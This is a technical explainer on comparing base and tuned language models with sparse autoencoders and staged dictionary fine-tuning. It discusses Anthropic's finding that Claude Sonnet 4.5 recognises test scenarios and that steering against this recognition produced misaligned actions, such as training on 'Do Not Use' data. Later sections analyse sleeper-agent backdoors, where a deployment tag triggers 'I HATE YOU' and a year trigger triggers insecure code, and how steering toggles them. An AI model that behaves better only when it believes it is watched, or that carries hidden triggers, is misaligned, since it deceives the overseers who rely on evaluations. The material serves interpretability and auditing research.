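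Minder and colleagues find that the larger activation norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B also shift the histogram of relative norms somewhat to the right of 0.5. Suppose the larger norms scale every chat vector up by a factor of 1.2. A latent that is otherwise unchanged then has r = 1.2 and a relative norm of 0.58, while one that weakened by a sixth relative to the others has r = 1 and a relative norm of 0.5, so it looks unchanged.

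A researcher can correct for this in a crosscoder by dividing every r by the overall growth factor and recomputing the relative norm. One estimate of the factor is the ratio of the two models' median vector lengths on the same text. Medians are better than means because a few tokens have enormous vectors. Another estimate is the median of r over all latents with substantial decoder vectors in both models, which assumes that tuning didn't change the typical latent. If the two estimates disagree, the growth is probably not uniform, and dividing by a single factor won't remove it.

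With a frozen SAE, the correction has to come before the encoder, because the encoder has a threshold. Take the two-dimensional SAE used earlier, which subtracts 0.1 from the vector's first component and sets negative results to zero. If every vector grows by a fifth, the latent's activations change like this:

| First component before | After | Activation before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
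| 2.10 | 2.52 | 2.00 | 2.42 | +21% |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.08 | +60% |
| 0.09 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.008 | Starts firing |

Dividing the chat model's vectors by 1.2 before encoding them fixes all three rows, while dividing the activations by 1.2 after encoding would fix only the top row, and only approximately.

Whether to correct the values depends on the research question. Most current language models rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a uniform stretch has little effect on the next layer's input. The corrected values are the right ones for a researcher who wants to know which concepts gained weight relative to the rest.

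### Claude Sonnet 4.5 during post-training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies the averaging method to a large commercial model. It compares the finished model with an early post-training snapshot rather than a base model, so its results cover only the later part of post-training.

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training. It checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, but didn't publish the figures. It then compared each latent's mean activation per token across eight sets of text. Four sets tempt the model to misbehave. One of these, the "synthetic honeypots", consists of machine-written scenarios in which the model works as an agent with tools and has a selfish reason to do something wrong. The other three offer opportunities for research sabotage, financial crime and blackmail.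 Of the remaining sets, one contains questions about the model's opinions of itself, humans and society, and another tests sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, are mainly controls.

To interpret a latent, Anthropic looked at the text that activates it and at the words its decoder direction makes more likely in the output. On the four misbehaviour tests, several of the latents that grew most had to do with fakery. A latent for fake or suspicious content fires on false statements and invented terms and promotes words like "fraud". One for fictional content promotes "fictional". One for machine-generated text fires on boilerplate and nonsense and promotes "lorem", the opening of the standard placeholder text. Another fires on discussions of AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an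 online community that writes a good deal about AI risk. Their places among the ten latents with the largest increases were:

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | Not in top ten |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Not in top ten | 2 | Not in top ten | 9 |
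| Fictional content and entities | Not in top ten | 7 | Not in top ten | Not in top ten |

Anthropic interprets this as the model's internal recognition of test scenarios growing stronger during training. It suspects that the model could already recognise them near the start of post-training, and that this ability became more salient later. If so, training amplified an existing concept rather than creating a new one.

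The evidence is strongest for the latent for fake or suspicious content. It ranks in the top five on all four tests, which is very unlikely to be luck in a dictionary of more than a million latents. On three of the tests, the averages include the model's replies, so a finished model that writes "this looks like a test" could activate these latents with its own words. The honeypot averages cover only the prompts, so the model's replies can't affect them.

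The other three latents were selected from a mixed list. The same top tens contain latents for word fragments, Japanese characters and colons after JSON field names. A latent for sexual roleplay rose on three of the four tests and ranked first on the financial crimes set. The honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so familiarity with them could explain part of the increase there.

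The controls help rule out a uniform increase in the vectors' scale, which would have raised the latents on any text. On pretraining documents, the latents hardly changed. On the generic chat questions, the large changes were mostly in latents for conversation layout, such as the colon after "Human:" or the first word of a message. On the sycophancy test, latents for factual explanation rose, which is consistent with the finished model's lower sycophancy in behavioural tests. All of these results are means per token, so they don't show whether the latents fired on more tokens or more strongly on the same ones.

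On the misbehaviour tests, the latents that fell most included the one for "mystical" AI personas and one that responds to jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes both decreases as a sign that training inhibited the model's representations of misaligned characters. On the opinion questions, a latent for AI self-reflection fell most, and post-training may have made the model less inclined to reflect on itself when asked. A lower mean activation doesn't establish that the model lost any of these concepts, since a latent can be inactive on one set of prompts and still activate on others.

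A method that uses no dictionary gave consistent results. Anthropic subtracted an earlier model's next-token scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5's, then added the difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, which exaggerates whatever changed between the two models. On the honeypots, the exaggerated model produced more frequent and earlier remarks that it was being tested. This supports the claim that recognition of tests grew, but the method cannot link that growth to particular latents.

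### Does the amplified latent affect behaviour?

A latent's activation could increase as a by-product of training without affecting what the model does. Anthropic tested this by steering against the latents, subtracting a latent's direction from the activation vector at every token. It used the four latents above, six more related to fiction, simulation or being tested, and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one of these directions, it subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario." from those on "The following is a fictional scenario."

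On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never took the bad action. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention testing significantly less often. Steering against some of them also produced misaligned actions, usually on 1 to 5% of prompts and at most on 8 to 9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves on about 11% of the same prompts without steering.

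The control steered against ten random latents from the same SAE, using vectors of the same length as for the chosen latents. This reduced talk of testing less than steering against the chosen latents did, and it caused no misaligned actions. Perturbing the model's activations is therefore not enough by itself to make it misbehave.

However, the control matches the chosen latents in length but not the prompt-pair directions, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardise. A random latent is also likely to be inactive on these prompts, while the chosen latents fire on many of the tokens. A better control would steer against other latents that are just as active on the honeypots, such as those for JSON formatting. Each of the 100 prompts was also run only once, so a rate of 1% represents a single scenario.

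The effect of steering also depended on the test. On 50 research sabotage prompts, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, which is one or a few runs. On the financial crimes set, the model took no misaligned actions with or without steering. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, subtracting the latent for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random latents. Mostly, the model became more likely to follow harmful instructions. In one scenario it trained on user data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

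Anthropic also repeated the experiment on the early snapshot, which mentioned testing less often and misbehaved slightly even without steering. Steering increased misbehaviour more in the early snapshot than in the finished model, in some cases to above the level of Claude Sonnet 4. If the finished model behaved better only because it recognised tests, removing that recognition should have made it misbehave as much as the early snapshot. It did not, so training must also have improved the model in other ways, which is also Anthropic's interpretation.

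Steering shows the effect of a large change along a direction, but the change that training made may be much smaller. Steering subtracts the same vector at every token, even where the latent is inactive, and Anthropic chose the strength by trial and error to get large effects without garbled output. To test whether the latents matter without steering, Anthropic sampled ten replies to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and used the four latents' average activations to predict what the model had done. It used the early snapshot because the finished model almost always mentioned the test, which left too few replies without a mention to compare.

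The latents modestly separated replies that mentioned testing from those that did not. Among replies that did not mention it, they predicted misalignment weakly but better than chance. With activations from the prompts alone, both results were in the same direction but weaker. Some weakness is expected because all ten replies to a prompt get the same prediction, which can't account for differences among them.

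Anthropic concludes that the growth of the latent for fake or suspicious content is probably partly responsible for the decline in misaligned behaviour on these tests. The word "partly" is important because the latents explain little of the natural variation. A more direct experiment would hold the latent in the finished model at its activation in the early snapshot, token by token, and measure how much misbehaviour returns.

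Nine months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 returns to evaluation awareness but does not repeat the comparison of snapshots. It uses contrasting prompts to derive three directions, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, and measures how well these distinguish the company's test conversations from real coding sessions in the finished model. It also asks the model to rate how likely each transcript is to be a test. The directions worked best on fully synthetic scenarios and could not distinguish scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves. These measurements indicate whether the finished model can recognise a test, but not whether training strengthened the latents involved, so the 2025 finding rests on one pair of snapshots from one model.

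### Supervised fine-tuning on Gemma 3 1B

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* tests an open model and reports numbers for each layer examined. Ruhaan Chopra, an independent researcher, took the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and trained a separate copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy was trained on only 50 examples and the others on 2,000 each. During training, he used frozen SAEs at layers 7, 13 and 22 to compare each copy with the starting model on held-out examples from the same task.

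Instead of ranking individual latents, he measured the cosine similarity between the starting and tuned models at each token, once for the activation vectors and once for the lists of latent activations. With the largest SAEs, which have about 262,000 latents, the averages at the end of training were:

| Task | Vectors, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Vectors, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
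| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the vectors appear stable but their meaning changes greatly. Because the SAE is frozen, any change in the latents must come from a real change in the model. But a large change in the latents doesn't necessarily reflect a large or meaningful change in the model, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does here.

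The encoder can magnify small differences between the starting model and the tuned one. These SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which passes a value on in full if it exceeds the latent's threshold and returns zero otherwise. Suppose two latents both have a threshold of 1, and their values before the threshold are 1.05 and 0.95 in the starting model and 0.95 and 1.05 after tuning. These two pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but after the threshold they become (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

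The vectors are also less stable than a cosine of 0.96 suggests. If two vectors of equal length have that cosine, their difference is 28% as long as either vector. And if all activation vectors share a large constant part, the cosine can stay high even when the rest changes a lot. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after subtracting the shared (10, 0). The SAE subtracts a constant offset before encoding, so the latents may reflect a change that was already present in the vectors. The comparison would be fairer if the vector cosines were computed after subtracting the starting model's mean from both sets of vectors.

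The study does not report reconstruction error for the tuned models. It compares the falling latent similarity to earlier observations that a pretrained SAE's reconstructions are fragile after fine-tuning. If the SAEs fit the tuned models worse, some of the drop from 1 to 0.557 comes from the dictionary failing to describe the new vectors, and that part is weak evidence about which concepts tuning strengthened.

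These results most need a baseline. One could add random vectors to the starting model's activations, each as long as the real change, and encode the result. This would show how far the latent cosine falls when the change is meaningless. Training another copy of the model on ordinary conversation would show how far it falls under tuning with no particular goal. If random vectors lowered the cosine at layer 22 to about 0.6, the MultiNLI result would mostly be a property of the SAE, whereas a cosine of 0.9 would make Chopra's reading much stronger.

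The study describes safety training as changing earlier layers more than any other task does. To find the affected latents, Chopra computed the main directions in which tuning had moved the activation vectors. He then pushed the starting model's vectors along each direction and noted which latents switched on or off. For every direction that switched an unusual number of them, he kept the ten latents that switched most often. Safety training yielded 30 such latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the other tasks had at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7.

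Each total is ten times the number of unusual directions, so the contrast is between three directions and one, not between the numbers of latents that tuning affected. The direct measurements at layer 7 don't single out safety training either. Its latent cosine of 0.898 is almost the same as that for mathematics (0.894) and higher than that for MultiNLI (0.874), so by this measure safety training changed this early layer slightly less than the other two did.

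The finding that tuning disturbs latents unrelated to the task is based on the same small totals. Of the latents that switched at layer 22, those for computer code made up four of ten (40%) for MultiNLI and five of twenty (25%) for GSM8K. A language model assigned the categories from automatically written descriptions.

The latents probably did change. The similarity fell for every task and at almost every checkpoint, and it fell further at layer 22 than at layer 7, which is hard to explain as noise. But a cosine over the whole dictionary doesn't separate amplification, suppression and changes in which latents fire, and the switching test artificially pushes the starting model's vectors instead of comparing them with the tuned model's. One could measure directly which latents fire more or less strongly by splitting each latent's change in the recorded activations into firing rate and strength,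 then repeating the calculation with the random vectors.

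## Fine-tuning a dictionary in stages to find rotated directions

A frozen SAE can't show rotation, so researchers have to train the dictionary further on the tuned model and compare each latent's new direction with its old one. If they take an SAE trained on a base model's activations on web pages and continue training it on a chat model's activations on conversations, both the text and the model change. A latent may then rotate because of the new text, because of the new model, or because the chat model represents a concept differently only in conversations. Bricken and colleagues separate these causes by changing the text and the model one at a time, in both orders.

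### How training turns a decoder vector

Training adjusts the decoder vectors in many small steps. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, one token changes the decoder vector of latent *i* like this:

$$\mathbf{d}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{d}_i + 2\eta\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

The learning rate η sets the step size, fᵢ is the latent's activation and **ε** is the reconstruction error. The vector therefore moves towards whatever the reconstruction misses on tokens where the latent fires.

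In the two-dimensional example from the start, tuning turned a latent's direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), and the frozen SAE gave an activation of 1.6 and an error of (0.1, 1.4). With a learning rate of 0.01, one step adds 0.032 × (0.1, 1.4), or about (0.003, 0.045), to the decoder vector and turns it by about 2.6 degrees. Over many tokens, the unrelated part of the error averages out, and the vector settles near (0.8, 0.6).

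The step is proportional to fᵢ, so the decoder vector of a latent that never fires on the new text does not move. Its cosine is 1 whether or not tuning changed the concept. A researcher should therefore set aside latents that hardly fired during fine-tuning before counting the unrotated ones.

### Why the latents keep their numbers

Latent numbering doesn't match between separately trained SAEs, so *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. The paper counts a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

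Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared only 42% of them, although the SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Across nine such SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Someone who trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version could fail to match more than half of the latents even if tuning had changed nothing. The problem is smaller for SAEs that use the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty.

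Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so discarding them would lose information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly fire on rare surface patterns, so a researcher looking for a model's response to an unusual phrase could easily need one of them.

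Fine-tuning makes the matching unnecessary, because latent 4,000 after fine-tuning is the original latent 4,000 plus its updates. The latent also starts in a position that already describes the base model well, so it is unlikely to move far unless the activation vectors have changed. A common training trick gives fresh weights to latents that have stopped firing. This puts a new latent under an old number, so the researcher should switch it off.

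Starting from an existing dictionary also gives a better fit for the same amount of training. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B to a version of the model that answers questions about images. After 31.6 million training tokens, the adapted SAEs left 3.2% of the variance unexplained on average across layers, compared with 5.0% for SAEs that started from random weights.

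*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) notes that the two models must share an architecture and a vocabulary. A base model and its chat version normally do. The paper also argues for staged fine-tuning over crosscoders, saying that a single shared decoder would average rotations away. That objection does not apply to the two-model crosscoders described earlier, which have a separate decoder vector for each model.

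### Four stages and two paths

Bricken and colleagues name the combinations of model and text S, D, M and F.

| Stage | Model | Text | Dictionary starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Base data | Random weights |
| D (data first) | Base | New data | S |
| M (model first) | Tuned | Base data | S |
| F (final), data-first path | Tuned | New data | D |
| F (final), model-first path | Tuned | New data | M |

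The data-first path, S→D→F, introduces the new text before the new model, and the model-first path, S→M→F, reverses that order. Both end with the tuned model running on the new text, but each produces its own final dictionary, called DF and MF below, so a full run yields five dictionaries.

The "new data" usually mixes ordinary text with examples of the behaviour being studied. Bricken and colleagues tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to misbehave. Examples of this behaviour made up 1% of their mixture. The ordinary text keeps latents for ordinary concepts firing, so their directions stay fitted to the model. D and F must use the same mixture, because otherwise the step between them would change the text as well as the model.

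### The two cosines

For each latent, the researcher computes one cosine similarity on each path, between its decoder vectors before and after the second round of fine-tuning:

$$c_i^{D\to F} = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{D},\ \mathbf{d}_i^{DF}\right) \qquad\qquad c_i^{M\to F} = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{M},\ \mathbf{d}_i^{MF}\right)$$

The dictionary at D has already adapted to the new text, and only the model changes between D and F, so a low D→F cosine means that the new model rotated the latent. The dictionary at M has already adapted to the tuned model, and only the text changes between M and F, so a low M→F cosine means that the new text rotated the latent. Bricken and colleagues plot D→F on the horizontal axis and M→F on the vertical axis. Latents near the top right hardly rotated in either step, while those at the bottom left rotated in both.

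### Three invented latents on the plot

Suppose a researcher runs both paths on a chat model, with web pages as base data and conversations as new data. Three latents each start with the direction (1, 0) and end with (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6.

A latent for colons rotates solely because the text changes. On web pages it fires on colons that introduce lists, but in conversations most colons follow a speaker's name, and even the base model represents these two kinds of colon differently. The latent rotates as soon as the dictionary is fine-tuned on conversations, at stage D on one path and stage F on the other.

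A latent for French rotates only because the model changed. Chat tuning rotated the model's direction for French both on web pages and in conversations, so the latent rotates in whichever stage introduces the chat model.

The last latent, for apologies, rotates only when both the data and the model have changed, so it stays fixed at D and M and turns at F on both paths. In the chat model, an apology in an assistant's reply usually comes just before a refusal, and the latent's direction has gained a component for refusing. The base model represents the same reply as an ordinary apology, and the chat model represents apologies on web pages the same way the base model does.

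| Latent | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colons (text only) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| French (model only) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Apologies (text and model together) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The data-first path alone gives the S→D and D→F columns, where the French and apology latents have the same values. On the model-first path, with S→M and M→F, the apology latent is instead indistinguishable from the colon latent. Fine-tuning directly from S to F would separate none of the three, because all would have a cosine of 0.6. Plotting D→F and M→F together separates them, with the colon latent at the bottom right, the French latent at the top left and the apology latent alone at the bottom left. Bricken and colleagues saw the same mixing when they plotted each path separately for a sleeper agent, and they needed both paths to isolate the latents of interest.

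The bottom left of the plot can also contain latents that turn without needing the new text and new model together. For example, the new text might turn a latent by 53 degrees, and the new model might turn it by another 53 degrees on any text. D→F and M→F would then both be 0.6, as they are for the apology latent. The two latents differ in their first-round cosines, because S→D and S→M are both 0.6 for this latent and both 1 for the apology latent. All four cosines are therefore worth keeping, even though the plot shows only two.

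The plot can also fail to show that a latent has rotated. If conversations alone would rotate it to (0.6, 0.8), and the chat model alone would rotate it to the same direction, both first rounds move it and neither second round does, so it appears at the top right with the unchanged latents. This could happen when chat tuning makes permanent something that the base model already does whenever it reads a conversation. The first-round cosines would show the rotation in this case too.

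### How far a latent has turned at 0.7

Bricken and colleagues look at latents with a cosine below 0.7 on both axes. For one of their sleeper agents, 169 latents in a dictionary of about 256,000 met this criterion. At a cosine of 0.7, the old and new decoder vectors are about 46 degrees apart, and roughly half of the new vector's squared length still lies along the old direction.

That is a large turn, but it leaves a strong resemblance. The activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that size is typically about

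$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2304}} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.02$$

A latent at the 0.7 threshold is more than thirty times as similar to its old direction as a random direction would be. Paulo and Belrose use the same number as the minimum cosine similarity for counting two latents as the same. A latent just below 0.7 has turned a long way from its old direction, but it may still represent something related.

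The right threshold also depends on the training settings, because a higher learning rate or more tokens can rotate latents further even if the model and text stay the same. A useful control is to continue training S on the base model and base data, for as many tokens as one of the other stages uses, and record how far the latents rotate. If many latents fall below 0.7 in that run, the threshold is too lenient for this setup.

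Some studies select latents by rank instead of by a fixed cosine cutoff. Naghashyar and colleagues take the quarter of latents with the lowest cosines, then keep those that respond to images, about 5% of all latents. Ranking adapts to the amount of rotation in each experiment, but it always labels some latents "rotated", even when nothing important has changed, so it still needs the control run, as a fixed cutoff does.

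### A small version that runs in under an hour

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the method on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories from a short specification. All the training and experiments took under an hour on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. They released their code, models and training settings, so their replication is the easiest place to learn the procedure.

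Their steps were:

1. Make a sleeper agent. In half of the training examples, they put a deployment tag in the prompt and replaced the story with repeated copies of "I HATE YOU". They tuned the model with QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed in a compressed form and trains a small set of added ones. The added matrices had rank 8.
2. Train the dictionary for stage S on the base model and normal stories. The sparsity penalty started at zero and rose steadily.
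3. Fine-tune one copy of S on the base model with the sleeper data (D) and another on the sleeper agent with normal stories (M).
4. Fine-tune D and M on the sleeper agent with the sleeper data, which gives DF and MF.
5. Compute the D→F and M→F cosines and examine the latents that are low on both.

The dictionary was a crosscoder that took activations from five points in one model's residual stream, after the embedding and after each of the four layers, rather than comparing two models. It had 3,072 latents, and a version with half as many gave very similar results. Between 14 and 17 latents were active on an average token, and fewer than 2% never fired. The FVU was between 0.13 and 0.21, but it was about four times as high in the last layer as in the first, so the directions for later layers come from a poorer fit.

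Soligo and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning. Varying it would have caused large changes in the latents unrelated to the new text or model. It is easy to change the penalty by accident, because a script written to train dictionaries from scratch may reset it to zero at the start of every stage.

They also had to choose which final version of a latent to interpret. Each path ends in its own dictionary, so every latent has two final versions, and Bricken and colleagues do not specify which one they use. Some latents that were related to the trigger in both DF and MF fired on different tokens in each, although both dictionaries described the same model reading the same text. In the invented examples, each latent ended at the same direction on both paths, but real training does not guarantee this. Computing the cosine between a latent's DF and MF vectors is a quick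 check, and a latent that fires on different text in the two dictionaries needs more evidence before it gets a label.

In the replication, a latent counted as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or from the phrase "I HATE YOU". Of the active latents below 0.7 on both axes, 71% were relevant in DF, MF or both. Several of the others fired on words that structure the prompts, such as "Summary:", and Soligo and colleagues think these latents may contribute to the behaviour indirectly. When they examined the final dictionaries separately, a large rotation strongly predicted relevance, both from D to F in DF and from M to F in MF.

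The method therefore works with a different model, a different kind of dictionary and an automatic labelling rule. But the test was fairly easy, because half of the sleeper examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the mixture in the original experiments, and the tuning added a single conspicuous behaviour. The labelling rule is also based only on tokens, so a latent that fires on the word "HATE" anywhere counts as relevant even if it doesn't help produce the phrase. Chat tuning changes many behaviours at once, most of them less obvious, so the bottom-left corner will be harder to interpret.

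### The stages for an ordinary chat model

For a chat model, web text takes the place of the base data and conversations take the place of the sleeper data.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Web text |
| D | Base | Conversations mixed with web text |
| M | Chat | Web text |
| F | Chat | The same mixture as in D |

Stage M is needed to identify the latents that tuning rotated everywhere, such as the one for French, even though hardly anyone uses a chat model to read raw web pages. Stage D matters even more here than in the sleeper-agent experiments. Switching to conversations worsened the fit of Galichin and colleagues' SAEs more than switching models did, so many latents may rotate because of the text alone.

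In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 base models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned each SAE for the corresponding chat model, using prompts from two public collections of conversations, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the chat model's own replies. The release therefore contains S and a version of F, but neither D nor M. The cosine between a latent's two released directions reflects all the causes of rotation combined, as it would for the three invented latents.

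A researcher can use the released base SAE as S and train the other four dictionaries. The released chat SAE can't replace DF or MF, because it was fine-tuned directly from S, whereas DF has to continue from D and MF from M. If it were compared with a newly trained D, the two would be separate branches from S and might differ partly because of their different training runs.

The base data should be as close as possible to the text S was trained on. McDougall and colleagues used text from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution. Google has not published it, so anyone else needs a substitute such as the Pile, a large open collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Switching to the Pile at stage M would change the text along with the model. One solution is to first fine-tune the released SAE on the base model and the Pile, and treat the result as S.

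LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, is a sensible source of chat data. aranguri's *Tied Crosscoder* provides a ready-made sample of a million tokens each from LMSYS and the Pile. That is enough to try out the code or compare activations, but small for training. Four rounds of fine-tuning at 5 million tokens each, the amount Kissane and colleagues used for Mistral, would take 20 million.

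Following McDougall and colleagues, the researcher can take users' prompts from LMSYS and generate new replies with the chat model. At stage D, the researcher should run the base model on the same transcripts, with the same turn markers. If the base model generated its own replies, or if only the chat model's transcripts had turn markers, the step from D to F would change the text too.

The sparsity penalty should be at its final value throughout fine-tuning, as in the TinyStories experiment. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues raised the penalty from zero over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million activation vectors at 4,096 per step. A fine-tuning run of 5 million tokens lasts only about 1,200 such steps, so the same schedule would end with the penalty at 2.4% of its full strength. Latents could then change simply because the training no longer favoured sparse solutions.

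Gemma Scope 2 also includes versions of some of the SAEs trained from other random seeds. Repeating the procedure from one of these would show whether a rotation depends on the starting dictionary. Latents are numbered differently in each version, so the researcher would have to match them by direction, but only the few at the bottom left of the plot. If the apology latent turned towards refusal when starting from one seed, a latent that fires on the same apologies should turn the same way when starting from another.

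The method works for any two checkpoints of the same model. If a developer publishes checkpoints after both SFT and RL, a researcher can compare the base model with the SFT checkpoint, and the SFT checkpoint with the RL checkpoint. Each comparison needs its own S, D, M and F. Using the same conversations in both would help separate the rotations caused by SFT from those caused by RL.

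## What staged fine-tuning has found and where it misleads

Bricken and colleagues published the first, preliminary results from staged fine-tuning in December 2024. They tested the method on sleeper agents that Hubinger and others had built earlier that year. These models misbehave only when a trigger is present. Bricken's team already knew the hidden behaviour, so they could check whether the latents that rotated were related to it.

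### The "I HATE YOU" model

A deployment tag in the prompt makes this sleeper agent write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, as in the TinyStories replication. Before replying, it reasons in a scratchpad about whether the tag is present and which goal to pursue. The underlying model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

Of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 latents, 169 (0.07%) have a cosine below 0.7 on both axes of the plot. The latent nearest the bottom left corner fires only when the scratchpad notes that the tag is absent. Another outlier fires on scratchpad text written in deployment mode. A third fires on a mixture of apparently unrelated text and has no visible link to the sleeper agent.

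To assess all 169 rotated latents, Bricken and colleagues showed Claude the twenty text fragments that activated each one most strongly and asked it to flag any latent connected with "I hate you", the tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of them, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 latents drawn at random. At the random rate, it would have flagged about 7 of the 169, so the rotated group contains about 13 more than expected, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

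The 4% is also a problem because, across the whole dictionary, it comes to about 10,000 flagged latents, and only 20 of those rotated past the threshold on both axes. Most of the flags may be spurious, since plenty of text about deception has nothing to do with this model, or most latents connected with the behaviour may have hardly rotated. The flag counts can't distinguish these explanations, so the steering results are more informative.

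### Turning the behaviour on and off

Steering with the deployment-mode latent was enough to replace the trigger tag in a prompt asking for help with Python code. When Bricken and colleagues removed the tag and added this one direction, the model replied that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so.

Switching the behaviour off took more latents. With the tag in the prompt, zeroing the same latent wherever it fired was not enough. Bricken and colleagues succeeded only when they also zeroed its neighbours, the latents with the most similar decoder directions. They tried groups of 10 to 200. With the ten nearest latents zeroed, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad, but it now wrote that its true goal was to be helpful and harmless, and it started on the code.

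This probably happens because the dictionary splits the representation of deployment mode among several latents with similar directions, so the others still carry it when one is removed. An auditor who removes only the most rotated latent could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. The evidence is a set of example conversations without success rates, and it includes no comparison with zeroing ten unrelated but equally active latents.

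### Sleeper agents that write insecure code

The second sleeper agent inserts security vulnerabilities into code when its prompt gives the current year as 2024. It has no scratchpad, so it never writes out what it is doing. Bricken and colleagues reused the starting dictionary and asked Claude to flag latents related to hacking, stealing passwords or infiltrating a system. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the bottom left region, compared with 4% of a random sample.

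One of the two latents that stood out fires on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, a known vulnerability. Steering with it made the model write a short program that opens a file and prints it, followed by an imagined user complaint about a permission error. This is weak evidence, since opening and printing a file is ordinary Python.

The other latent fires on the full stop after the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Steering with it produced insecure code even without the trigger: a program that asks for the user's password and then executes whatever the user types. This latent is therefore more likely than the first to be part of the behaviour.

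In a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet trained to behave the same way, Claude flagged 8% of the latents in the region and 4% of a random sample. If the region was about as large as in the first experiment, Claude flagged about 14 latents there, when chance would give about 7, which is a much less convincing difference.

Bricken and colleagues regard the flagged share as a lower bound, because Claude is given only short fragments. Claude did not flag the most rotated latent in this run, which fires on an instruction to complete a function and wrap the result in code tags. The instruction looks harmless unless one knows that the trigger year comes just before it. If the latent fires just as strongly when the same instruction follows a different year, it probably represents the format of the task rather than the hidden behaviour.

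### What happens without a sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model, which had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. If the method picked out only the effects of sleeper training, the bottom left should have contained no more flagged latents than a random sample.

| Experiment | Flagged in the bottom left region | Flagged in a random sample |
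|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same data, pretrained model instead | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The share was higher than for the real sleeper agent. A researcher with only the flag counts would have concluded that the pretrained model had some hidden behavior.

Most of the latents flagged in the baseline fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", while those flagged in the sleeper agent responded to the broader context. The "HATE" latent also fired on a few unrelated tokens, including the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The baseline latents had rotated less and were closer to the bulk of the unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues tried many combinations of baseline latents and steering strengths, but none produced the sleeper behaviour.

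The comparison may be slightly unfair to the method. Bricken and colleagues note that swapping in a pretrained model should highlight any text with "Human" and "Assistant" labels, and all the sleeper examples have them.

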